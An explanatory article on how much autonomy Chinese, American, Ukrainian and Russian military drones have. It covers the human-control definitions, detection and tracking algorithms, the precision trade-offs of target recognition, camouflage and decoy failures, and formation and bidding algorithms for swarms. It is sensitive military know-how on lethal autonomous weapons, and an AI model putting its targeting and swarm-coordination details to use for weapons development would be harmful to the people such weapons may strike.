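# Autonomous target recognition and formation flying in Chinese and American military drones

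## What do drones do on their own, and what do people still decide?

A military drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Some drones only carry cameras, some drop or fire weapons and return, and some crash into the target and explode. Usually a person on the ground flies the drone over a radio link. China and the United States are both building drones that need less human control. Onboard software recognises and follows targets, and groups of drones coordinate their own flight. It is hard to tell from news reports how much these drones do on their own, because "autonomous" can mean anything from having an autopilot to finding and striking targets with nobody watching.

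Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argue in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that calling a machine autonomous means nothing until one names the task. A toaster and a landmine both run on a simple switch and work without supervision, and they differ only in what the switch does. A more intelligent machine also does not necessarily do more tasks alone. For a drone, the useful question is therefore which parts of an attack a person carries out and which parts the software does.

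### The steps of an attack

Scharre and Horowitz list the tasks that make up an attack, from acquiring and tracking a target to detonation. The table below arranges similar tasks in the order a small attack drone would perform them, though some overlap in practice.

| Step | What a remote pilot does | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate | Steers by the video picture and a map | Follows a programmed route, and can keep its position from camera images when satellite navigation fails |
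| Search | Points the camera and watches the screen | Flies a search pattern over a given area |
| Detect | Notices that something is there | Marks objects in camera, heat or radar data |
| Classify | Judges whether it is a tank, a truck or a bus | Assigns the object to a class |
| Track | Keeps the object in the picture | Keeps hold of the same object as it moves |
| Select | Picks the object to attack | Ranks objects by preset rules and picks one |
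| Authorise | Approves the strike, or gets a commander's approval | Can only act on an approval that a person gave earlier |
| Guide to the target | Flies the final approach by hand | Steers the final approach |
| Assess | Checks the result, often through another drone's camera | Compares images from before and after |

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this division of work in combat, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. The typical weapon there is the first-person-view drone, a small, cheap aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera and controls its tilt, turn and thrust by hand. One Ukrainian company sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that adds automatic target recognition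 (ATR), software that finds objects in sensor data and sorts them into classes. These include infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. The company says the module locks on from a kilometre away. In March 2025, CSIS found that the software in Ukrainian use mostly did not go beyond basic recognition and tracking to rank targets and recommend one to the operator.

Authorising a strike differs from the other steps in the table, which are technical tasks that software can do well or badly. It requires judging that the object is a lawful target and that the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, holds that human commanders and combatants must make that judgement and remain accountable for it, whatever the machine does. On this view,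 when a drone strikes without further human approval, the person who switched it on gave the approval earlier, and may have known nothing about the particular vehicle it would hit.

### Four kinds of drone that reports mix up

With a *remotely piloted drone*, a person does nearly everything in the table. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, described the drones of their day this way, with little automation and a person controlling any use of weapons at all times. This was still normal in Ukraine a decade later. Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, according to CSIS, about half of one percent of that year's total of nearly two million drones.

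With a *drone that steers itself to a chosen target*, the operator finds and confirms the target, and the software flies only the last stretch, which Breaking Defense (2025) puts at 100 to 1,000 metres. This is called terminal guidance. Russian developers are working on it too. An analyst in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* says that operators still determine the target, but drones increasingly pursue it alone. Scharre and Horowitz trace the principle to a German torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. The main difference today is that the seeker fits on a very cheap aircraft and works from an ordinary camera picture.

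A *drone that proposes targets for approval* searches for targets, classifies them and selects one, then waits for a person to approve the attack. The usual example comes from air defence. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* says the American Patriot anti-missile system can select targets by itself but cannot fire until a person presses a button marked "Confirm". Scharre and Horowitz, however, list Patriot among the systems that fire by themselves while a person supervises. Both accounts may be right and describe different modes of the same system. If so, classifying a weapon requires knowing its mode as well as its name.

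The last type is the *drone that selects and attacks by itself*. The clearest example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition (a weapon that circles over an area until a target turns up). It searches for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds a match. Its operator knows the area and the type of target but not which radar it will hit. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other loitering munition in service that worked like this. Radars are unusually easy to recognise because, unlike trucks, they broadcast their own signal.

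It is unclear whether any army now has a drone that can do the whole sequence against ordinary ground targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande that argues for more autonomy in American forces, states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself and that Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements can hardly both be true if "autonomous" means the same thing in each.

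A drone that proposes targets can differ very little in practice from one that attacks by itself. Both need the same sensors and recognition software, and the only difference may be a single line of code that makes the drone wait for a person's answer. Video of a successful strike won't show whether a person approved it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and lawyers describe the same differences with the image of a loop, the cycle from finding a target to striking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, sets out the three standard terms:

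- Human in the loop: the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. This covers "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch. In everyday use the term means that a person must approve each attack before it happens.
- Human on the loop: the weapon selects and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the weapon selects and attacks by itself, and no person steps in after activation.

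Whether a person is "in the loop" depends on which part of an attack the term refers to. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires, and the missile then flies to a region of sky, switches on its own radar and works out the interception. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but not if it refers to the missile's final guidance. The CSIS study of Ukraine uses the term in both senses. Its summary describes Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop, while a later passage describes a drone locking on and continuing "without a human in the loop". Both passages concern the same drone, but the first is about choosing the target and the second is about flying to it.

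Being on the loop can also give a person little control. Scharre and Horowitz point out that with fast defensive weapons, the supervisor may be unable to prevent a mistaken shot and can only stop the ones after it.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. In the ICRC's account, a weapon selects a target when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed, and the match triggers the use of force. This doesn't require intelligence, and mines and some ship-defence guns meet the description. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates alone or locks on to a target that a person has already defined. By this definition, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon, but the self-steering Ukrainian drone is not.

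Experts disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service separates supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones, while the ICRC counts both as autonomous. The ICRC's definition fits the plain meaning of the word better, because a supervised weapon can fire without any action by the person who is able to stop it. Scharre and Horowitz object to any definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons, because the worry was always about future ones. Bondar and Mande want to widen the term to include command software that assigns targets to many drones at once. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a field in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09,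 the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, within 90 days. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the existing policy does not require a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials often claim it does.

### Why armed forces want it

The most immediate reason to let drones act on their own is jamming. A jammer broadcasts strong radio energy on the frequencies a drone uses and drowns out the operator's signal. CSIS reports that Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a piloted drone tends to lose its link in the last seconds of the approach. A drone that has locked onto its target from outside the jammer's range can finish the approach without a signal. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth also block radio links. The Congressional Research Service gives the same reason for American interest in autonomous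 weapons, which could operate where communications are poor or absent.

Operators are scarce too. *Defining Autonomy* counts three to six people for one first-person-view drone strike, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who makes the decision. Flying by hand takes long practice, but CSIS's interviewees said that soldiers learn to use the self-guiding versions in half an hour to a day.

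Speed matters most in defence. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that at least 30 countries had or were developing weapons that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. People supervise these weapons rather than approve each shot, because approval would take too long. The problem is milder for attack drones, where CSIS mentions signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has left.

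The last reason for automation is that units need fewer drones to hit each target. Ukrainian interviewees told CSIS that self-guidance on the final approach raised the share of drones that reach their target from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. If each drone succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a unit needs on average 1/*p* drones per hit. That makes five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones, which is consistent with CSIS's report that the number per target fell from eight or nine to one or two. This agreement doesn't confirm the figures, because both sets come from the same round of interviews, partly with companies that sell the equipment. The gain is smaller for highly skilled pilots, who already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand and see an improvement closer to a doubling.

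### From one drone to many

None of this yet lets one person direct a large group. For that, the drones must also be able to fly together, which is a separate ability from choosing targets. To hold formation, a drone needs its own position, its neighbours' positions and the gap to keep, but no information about what is on the ground. Drones in light shows fly this way. A Harpy can select a target while flying alone. Footage of a hundred drones in formation is therefore no evidence that any of them can tell a tank from a tractor. In a swarm, the drones coordinate among themselves without a pilot for each one, so they must divide up the work as well as hold formation. As of March 2025, CSIS had found only small experiments with swarms in Ukraine.

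At three to six people per strike, twenty simultaneous strikes would take 60 to 120 people. Coordinated flight removes the need for most of the pilots, target recognition replaces most of the people watching screens, and terminal guidance replaces flying by hand at the end. People still select targets and authorise strikes, and one person could in principle do both for the whole group.

But that person's time doesn't grow with the number of drones. Suppose twenty drones each propose a target in the same minute and the operator spends 30 seconds on each. The last drone waits ten minutes, by which time its target has probably moved. To go faster, the operator can spend less time on each target or approve several at once. A person is still choosing the targets when the operator approves an attack on one particular column of tanks, and the American definition of human in the loop explicitly allows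 approval of specific groups of targets. But if the operator approves attacks on any armoured vehicle that enters a certain area in the next half hour, the target profile determines what the drones hit. The group of drones is then an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, even though a person approved the attacks.

People who call for meaningful human control have this situation in mind. They want people to keep enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. ICRC (2026) describes the danger as a user being unable to determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that how much understanding, time and power would be enough is an open question even among those who want the requirement.

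## How does a drone recognise and follow a target?

If an operator approves attacks on any armoured vehicle in an area, the targets depend on which objects the drone's software classifies as armoured vehicles. On a small drone with a camera, that software is usually a detector, a neural network that receives one picture and returns a list of objects. Each object is listed with a box (a rectangle around it), a class such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A second program, the tracker, works out which box in the next picture belongs to the same object. A drone that only steers itself to a chosen target does not need the detector.

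### From a picture to a list of objects

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Rules for what a tank looks like in those numbers are too hard to write by hand, so developers train a neural network on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around the objects and named them. The network starts with random settings. A training program compares its predictions with the human labels and adjusts its millions of settings slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The drone then carries the finished network, which normally does not change in flight.

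A common type of detector handles each camera frame in four steps:

1. The software shrinks the frame to a fixed size, often 640 by 640 pixels.
2. Layers of small filters pass over it. The early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the later ones to combinations of these, such as a wheel or a gun barrel.
3. The last layers divide the picture into three grids, with cells 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide for small, medium and large objects. That makes 6,400, 1,600 and 400 cells. For every cell the network puts out a possible box and a score for each class.
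4. Nearly all of these 8,400 candidates score close to zero. The program drops every candidate below a set score, the confidence threshold. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

The detector's score reflects how strongly the picture resembles the training examples, and it can be high for an object those examples never included. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that nine out of ten such objects really are tanks. The detector is also limited to the classes its developers gave it. If those are tank, truck and car, it will either miss a combine harvester or label it as one of the three.

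### Precision, recall and the threshold

Recall is the share of real targets that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are real targets. When targets are rare, a detector can easily have high recall and low precision.

Suppose a drone's camera captures 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military vehicles. The detector finds 95 percent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 990 objects. On average it reports 9.5 true targets and 19.8 false ones. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is therefore 9.5 / 29.3, or about 32 percent, even though it classifies 98 percent of all the objects correctly.

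The reason is the rarity of the targets. If *r* is the recall, *f* the share of other objects that the detector wrongly flags, and *s* the share of real targets among everything in view, then

precision = *rs* / (*rs* + *f*(1 − *s*))

On a test range with 1,000 objects, half of them military vehicles, the same detector correctly flags 475 vehicles and wrongly flags 10 other objects, a precision of 98 percent. A successful demonstration among parked tanks is therefore weak evidence of how well the same drone would identify targets over a town.

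Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below is the example just given. The other two rows use invented but plausible rates for the same detector with a lower and a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Military vehicles found | Other objects wrongly flagged | True reports | False reports | Vehicles missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 99 | 0.1 | 9% |
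| Middle | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 0.5 | 32% |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 7 | 2 | 3 | 78% |

The best row depends on what happens after a report. A reconnaissance drone can use a low threshold if someone has time to check the results, but at 30 seconds each, the 109 reports in the first row would take almost an hour. Checking also helps less if operators tend to trust the machine. If the drone attacks without asking, each false report may become a strike on the wrong object, and even the last row contains two false reports for every seven correct ones. To reach 90 percent precision while finding 95 percent of the vehicles, the detector could wrongly flag only about one object in 940. No single threshold suits every mission, which may be why the American Swarm Forge project requires thresholds that can change during a mission.

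Researchers usually summarise the trade-off between precision and recall in one number, average precision. They plot precision against recall as they lower the threshold, then take the area under the curve. A perfect detector scores 100 percent. A detector's box normally counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5.

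### What the training pictures must show

A detector for drones needs to be trained on pictures taken from drones. From above, a car looks like a small rectangle with no visible wheels, and a network trained only on street-level pictures may not recognise it. The training pictures must also cover the weather, light, backgrounds and partly hidden objects that the drone will encounter, and include many harmless things that look like targets.

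The standard public collection of drone images is VisDrone, filmed over 14 Chinese cities. According to *DroneScan-YOLO* (2026), it has 6,471 training images and 471,266 labelled objects in ten classes, including pedestrians, cars, vans and buses. It includes no tanks, and armies rarely publish the pictures of tanks they have.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on 3,316 frames of military footage. Six of the families were versions of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a fast design that dates from 2016. The footage was unpublished, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. It came from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility, and shows people, cars, T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles, sometimes behind trees or in snow.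 The researchers made the task easier by merging everything into two classes, person and vehicle, but the best detector still reached an average precision of only 29.3 percent. With small objects filmed from the air, none reached 10 percent on a stricter version of the score that also rewards drawing boxes tightly around the objects.

Extra training on VisDrone raised the detectors' best score on the aerial footage from 18.7 to 27.1 percent, but lowered their best score on ground-level footage from 29.7 to 21.9 percent.

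These figures probably understate what military drones can do. An army with its own labelled footage would train on it, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that this step is still crucial. Some scores were also low because boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which hardly matters if the aim is to notice the tank. All the aerial footage came from one site in France. But the test shows that nobody can download a civilian detector, put it on a drone and expect it to find military vehicles reliably.

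### What fits on a small drone

Small objects are hard to recognise partly because they occupy so few pixels. At a distance of one kilometre, a camera with a 60-degree field of view covers an area about 1,150 metres wide. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, a seven-metre tank at that distance is 12 pixels long. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels wide reduces the tank to 4 pixels, half the width of a cell in the finest grid. The Ukrainian module that supposedly locks on from a kilometre away must therefore have a zoom lens or some way to avoid shrinking the image.

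One way to detect small objects is to cut the full frame into tiles and run the detector on each. A frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels needs at least six tiles of 640 by 640, which takes about six times the computation, so a processor that could handle 30 whole frames a second now manages five. Larger networks also generally did better than smaller ones in the test by Liezenga and colleagues. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) cites a survey of more than 60 detectors built on the transformer, a newer network design. These detectors outperformed older designs on small objects but needed too much computation for live use on a drone.

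A bigger processor adds weight, heat and cost and drains the battery. The cost matters especially on a drone that explodes on its only flight. The accuracy that a laboratory reports for a large network on a desktop computer therefore does not apply to a cheap attack drone.

### Following an object from frame to frame

A detector processes each frame separately. If it finds a truck in one frame and a truck in a slightly different place a thirtieth of a second later, it does not link the two. The tracker links them by repeating a short cycle.

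First it predicts. If the truck was at pixel 400 and moving right by 5 pixels a frame, it should now be at pixel 405. Then it compares this with the new measurement. Say the detector puts the truck at 411. Either the truck has sped up or the box is slightly off, so the tracker corrects its estimate to somewhere in between. The Kalman filter, a method from 1960, chooses the point according to how uncertain each number is:

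estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction), with *K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the variance of the prediction and *R* the variance of the measurement, so a larger value means more uncertainty. With *P* = 4 and *R* = 8, *K* is one third and the estimate is 407. With a noisier detector, *R* would be larger and the estimate would stay closer to 405. The filter corrects the truck's speed in a similar way. If the truck disappears behind a tree, the tracker keeps predicting without measurements, and *P* grows until the truck reappears or the tracker drops the target.

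When several trucks are in view, the tracker must also match each detection to a track. It scores every possible pair on the distance between the predicted and measured positions, and often on differences in appearance. It then picks the set of pairs with the lowest total score. When two similar trucks pass close to each other, the wrong pairing can have the lower score, and the tracks swap vehicles. Engineers call this an identity switch. It could be a serious error on an armed drone, because a person may have approved an attack on one truck and the approval would now apply to the other.

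Tracking can also remove some false alarms, because the software can wait until an object has appeared in several frames before reporting it. This filters out brief false detections but not persistent ones, such as a shed roof that looks like a truck in every frame.

Prediction gets much harder when the drone manoeuvres, because every turn shifts the whole image. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Smooth-Motion Assumptions*, built a test for this at Xidian University in China. They flew a small commercial drone at 80 to 120 metres over streets, campuses and industrial sites, with deliberate turns and sudden changes of speed, and labelled 42 videos. They then compared eleven trackers on seven of the videos and counted between 256 and 6,452 identity switches per tracker. Every tracker missed more objects than it falsely detected. TrackTrack, which had the fewest switches, missed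 about 71,000 of roughly 263,000 labelled boxes, or 27 percent (the total is calculated from its published accuracy score). The software had been trained on other videos from the same collection, so it would probably do worse in unfamiliar places.

Drones can track other drones in the same way. *EECTracker* (Chu, Song and colleagues, 2026), from the Beijing Institute of Technology, uses the fact that aircraft in a swarm tend to move together. When one fades against a cloud, the software estimates its position from the motion of the rest. A low-scoring detection can continue an existing track but cannot start a new one, which reduces the trade-off shown in the threshold table.

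The tracker's accuracy score is 100 percent minus its misses, false detections and identity switches, each as a share of the objects actually present. It scored 84.71 percent on videos of real flights, but only 36.19 percent on a simulated set in which more than 97 percent of the drones are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. In both tests, the tracker ran at about 22 frames a second on a desktop graphics card.

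### Holding a patch that a person has marked

The self-steering drones used in combat in Ukraine can follow a target with less than this. Once the operator has marked the target on the screen, the software copies the pixels under the mark. In each new frame, it searches near the target's last position for the patch that most resembles the copy.

*Handcrafted and Deep Trackers* (2018), a review of the field, describes a classic way to follow a target, the correlation filter. The software builds a filter from the first image patch containing the target, then compares it with each position in the next frame. It takes the best match as the target's new position. The software then updates the filter with the latest pixels to keep up as the angle and light change.

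In terminal guidance, the drone also steers itself toward the target. The autopilot uses the patch's position in the picture to work out which way to turn, and repeats the correction with each new position.

The software tracks the marked object by comparing patterns of pixels, without classifying it, so it would follow a haystack or a school bus just as well as a tank. Only the person who marked the object identified what it was. The software will not detect that person's mistake, or civilians who walk up to the vehicle after the radio link is lost.

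Tracking the patch is also difficult. An object looks ten times as wide from 50 metres as from 500, so a filter of fixed size covers only part of it as the drone approaches. If a tree hides a truck for a few frames, the update may copy the tree into the filter, and the drone then follows the tree. The tracker can also switch to a nearby truck of the same kind.

*Architecture and evaluation protocol for transformer-based visual object tracking in UAV applications* (Borne, Notin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a small onboard computer adds to these difficulties. The researchers gave modern trackers a box around the object in the first frame of each video and no further help. On a standard set of drone videos, one tracker kept its box on the object in 82.8 percent of frames when it could process every frame without delay. An onboard computer could process only about ten of the 30 frames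 in each second of video, and each result arrived late. When the researchers simulated similar limits, the figure fell to 63.9 percent. Adding a Kalman-type filter that also corrected for the camera's own movement raised it to 69.8 percent.

On a second set of videos, the slower speed lowered the same tracker's score by less than two percentage points, so the loss depends heavily on the footage. Fast movement was the worst case. In clips with rapid motion, taken from a set to which the researchers had added artificial obstructions, the basic tracker first lost the object 16 percent of the way through on average. An attack drone moves fast towards its target in its last seconds, and if the link is jammed, no operator can mark the target again.

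### Why recognition fails

A detector works best on pictures like those it trained on. Engineers call a difference between the training pictures and those seen in use "domain shift". *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, lists soil, vegetation, shadows, season and camera angle among the possible causes. Infrared cameras help at night, but they do not eliminate domain shift. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) points to large differences in altitude, weather and sensor between collections of infrared images.

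Recognition accuracy can vary widely even between videos from the same war. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 cropped images of vehicles from three public videos filmed in Ukraine. The model named the vehicle type correctly 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. The researchers link the difference to video quality. An average over the three videos would have hidden the low score on the third. The model was not specially trained for military use and did not have to find the vehicles first, so these results do not show how well any weapon in use performs.

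Camouflage similarly reduces detection accuracy. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle, none of them camouflaged. Its average precision was 86.6 on ordinary test photographs and 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles. Branches and nets lowered precision the most because they break up a vehicle's outline. Camouflage that changes the surface but leaves the shape visible lowered it by only about 11 points.

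Most of these test photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles were still easy to see. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart, but from a drone's distance it would presumably also miss many vehicles entirely. When the researchers used an image generator to add camouflage to the training pictures, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. Developers can therefore recover some of the lost performance, as long as they know roughly what the camouflage will look like.

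Decoys fool the detector in the opposite way. A good dummy tank has the shape and colours that the network has learned to detect, so it may get a high score. Raising the threshold removes only low-scoring objects, so it may not remove the dummy. Other sensors may help, since plastic and steel differ in heat and in how they reflect light. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a collection of 3,726 image samples that combine infrared with two other kinds of imaging and label metal and plastic tanks as separate classes, presumably with decoys in mind. A cheap drone with one ordinary camera lacks this extra information.

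### From "tank" to lawful target

Even a detector that never confused one vehicle with another would not be enough to answer the legal question, because Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 and a correct label does not show whose tank it is. If two of the ten military vehicles in the example with 1,000 objects belong to the drone's own side, an average of 7.6 of the detector's 29.3 reports are enemy vehicles. The useful share drops from 32 to 26 percent, even though the detector makes no more mistakes than before.

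An enemy tank may also be off limits for the moment, because its crew is surrendering or because an attack would kill too many civilians nearby. Trucks are often even harder to judge, since the same model can carry ammunition or flour. Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would still have to assess the threat, because their detectors report only "vehicle" or "person". More specific classes would help but not solve the problem, since a class describes what an object looks like, and whether someone may attack it depends on who is using it, what for, and who else is there.

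Some of those facts are visible in principle. Developers could train a detector to recognise a white flag or a red cross, although these may be only a few pixels wide from the air and training pictures of them are probably scarce. Other facts are hidden from the drone, such as who is in the cellar of the house beside the tank, and more training would not reveal them.

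## How do many drones fly in formation and divide the work?

Software for flying in groups began with animated birds. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, an American computer-graphics programmer, wanted to show a flock on screen without drawing a path for every bird. He gave each simulated bird the same three rules:

- Separation: steer away from neighbours that come too close.
- Alignment: match the speed and direction of the neighbours.
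- Cohesion: steer towards the middle of the neighbours.

Each bird reacted only to the birds around it, and none of them led, yet the flock turned together and parted around obstacles. Engineers have borrowed from birds ever since. In *无人机仿鸟群协同控制发展现状及关键技术*, a Chinese review of bird-like drone control, He, Chen and colleagues (2024) call applying flock behaviour to drones an important way to coordinate them.

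The three rules keep a group together but give it no particular shape. To fly in a line or a circle, each drone also needs a desired position relative to the others. The shape affects how well the group can locate what it sees. A camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so two drones that view a truck from different sides can locate it better than two flying next to each other. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Optimal Formation Geometry Design for Multimodal UAV Cooperative Perception*, chose formations for this purpose and improved accuracy by up to 20 percent over positions sampled from a hemisphere. They tested this only in simulation. One of them works at a design institute of AVIC, China's state-owned aircraft maker.

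Many drones can fly at once without coordinating. Iranian Shahed attack drones, for example, each follow a route that the crew uploads before launch, so none needs to react to another. Strategists still sometimes call a hundred of them a "rudimentary swarm", according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*.

### Who works out where each drone goes?

In the simplest arrangement, one drone leads, either flying a route or steered by a person, and every follower keeps a set distance and direction from it, such as ten metres behind and ten to the left. The followers need little software and little data. But if the leader crashes or its signal drops out, they have nothing to follow until another drone takes over. A rigid formation is also hard to fly between trees and houses.

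Under central control, one computer collects every drone's position, plans all the routes and sends each drone its own. Because it has all the data, it can look for the best plan for the whole group. But every drone needs a working link to that computer, and an enemy can stop the whole group by jamming the computer's signals or destroying it.

With neighbour-based control, each drone steers using its own position and the positions of a few nearby drones. Losing one aircraft disrupts the group little, and each onboard computer's workload hardly grows as the group gets larger. However, no computer has information about the whole group, so the group may settle on a poor plan, and a correction takes time to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

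Engineers call a system decentralised when the drones do their own planning, however much they communicate. In some decentralised systems, every drone constantly sends data to every other drone, so the group depends on radio nearly as much as a centrally controlled one.

### Holding a line with only the neighbours' data

The standard neighbour-based rule is called consensus. Let *x*ᵢ be the position of drone *i*, *r*ᵢ its wanted position, and *g* the gain, a number that sets how strongly the drone corrects. At each step,

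new *x*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *g* × Σⱼ [(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ) − (*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)]

The sum runs over the neighbours *j* of drone *i*. For each neighbour, the drone subtracts the wanted gap from the actual gap and moves by a fraction of the difference. If *e*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ is the drone's error, the same rule becomes

new *e*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ + *g* × Σⱼ (*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ)

Suppose three drones should be at 0, 5 and 10 metres along a line but are actually at 0, 4 and 11. Their errors are 0, −1 and 1. The middle drone receives data from both others, and the outer drones only from the middle one. With a gain of 0.25, the errors after one step are:

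- Drone 1: 0 + 0.25 × (−1 − 0) = −0.25
- Drone 2: −1 + 0.25 × [(0 + 1) + (1 + 1)] = −0.25
- Drone 3: 1 + 0.25 × (−1 − 1) = 0.5

Repeating the step moves the drones towards their wanted positions:

| Step | Drone 1 (wanted: 0) | Drone 2 (wanted: 5) | Drone 3 (wanted: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 4.75 | 10.5 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 4.94 | 10.31 |
| 10 | −0.03 | 5.00 | 10.03 |

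Drone 1 starts in the right place but moves out of it because it positions itself only by its gap to drone 2, and that gap is a metre too short. It drifts back over the next steps.

The rule corrects the gaps between the drones but not the position of the group, because it never changes the average error. In the example the average is zero, so each drone ends up in the right place. If all three drones were 100 metres too far east, every gap would be correct and none would move. So at least one drone also has to steer by something outside the group, such as a satellite position or the vehicle the group is following.

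If the gain is too high, the errors grow. With a gain of 1, the errors in the example become −1, 2 and −1 after one step and 2, −4 and 2 after the next, and they keep doubling in size. A long line settles slowly even with a suitable gain, because a correction travels only from one drone to the next at each step. With three drones and a gain of 0.25, the slowest part of the error halves about every 2.4 steps. With ten drones in a line and the same gain, halving takes 28 steps. More links between the drones would speed this up but require more messages.

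Consensus does not prevent collisions either. Two drones swapping places could fly into each other, so engineers add something like Reynolds's separation rule.

### Dividing the work

A formation does not determine which drone searches which area or follows which vehicle. Engineers call this second problem task allocation. Take two drones and two areas to search, with these distances:

| | First area | Second area |
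|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 km | 3 km |
| Drone B | 3 km | 9 km |

The best division sends drone A to the second area and drone B to the first, for a total of 6 kilometres. An obvious method, matching the nearest drone and area first, sends A to the first area and leaves B with the 9-kilometre flight to the second, for a total of 11 kilometres. With the best division, drones also reach both areas sooner, because at equal speeds the later drone arrives after 3 kilometres instead of 9.

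With two drones and two areas, a program can compare both ways to divide the work. There are 3.6 million ways to assign ten drones to ten areas, and about 2.4 billion billion ways to assign twenty drones to twenty areas. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have had methods that find the best assignment without trying them all, and an ordinary computer can easily handle twenty drones. The problem becomes much harder when each drone has to visit several areas one after another. These methods also usually require collecting all the distances in one place, which means central control.

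Drones can reach the same division by bidding. Each area has a price in kilometres, which starts at zero and which a drone adds to its flying distance when it compares the areas:

1. For drone A, the first area is 1 kilometre closer than the second. It bids slightly more than that difference, 1.1, for the first area.
2. For drone B, the first area now costs 3 + 1.1 = 4.1 kilometres and the second still costs 9. It raises the price of the first area to 6.1, slightly more than the 6 kilometres it would lose by going to the second.
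3. For drone A, the first area now costs 2 + 6.1 = 8.1 kilometres and the second costs 3. It takes the second area, and the bidding ends.

A drone's bid only measures how much farther it would have to fly if it went elsewhere, which is 1 kilometre for A and 6 for B. If the drones instead announced their distances and the shortest one won, A would win the first area and the group would be back at 11 kilometres.

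Drones can bid for areas without a central auctioneer. Each drone keeps a list of the highest bid for each area and which drone made it, and sends the list to its neighbours. When two lists differ, both drones keep the higher bid, so the lists eventually agree if the links hold. In practice, bids also reflect things like battery charge, sensors and, on armed drones, remaining munitions.

### When messages are lost

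If drone B's bid never reaches drone A, both fly to the first area and neither searches the second. If a drone crashes, the other drones' lists still show its area as taken. When drones send regular status messages, the others can put a silent drone's area up for bidding again after several seconds. But jamming also causes silence, so the first drone may still be doing its job when a second one arrives. On a search, the duplication wastes some battery, but armed drones could strike a vehicle that is already burning, possibly after people have come to help the crew.

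Lost links also distort formations. If drones 2 and 3 in the example lose contact at the start, drones 1 and 2 settle at −0.5 and 4.5 metres, and drone 3 stays at 11. The gap between drones 2 and 3 is then 6.5 metres instead of 5, and the drones on either side of the lost link have no data that would reveal the error.

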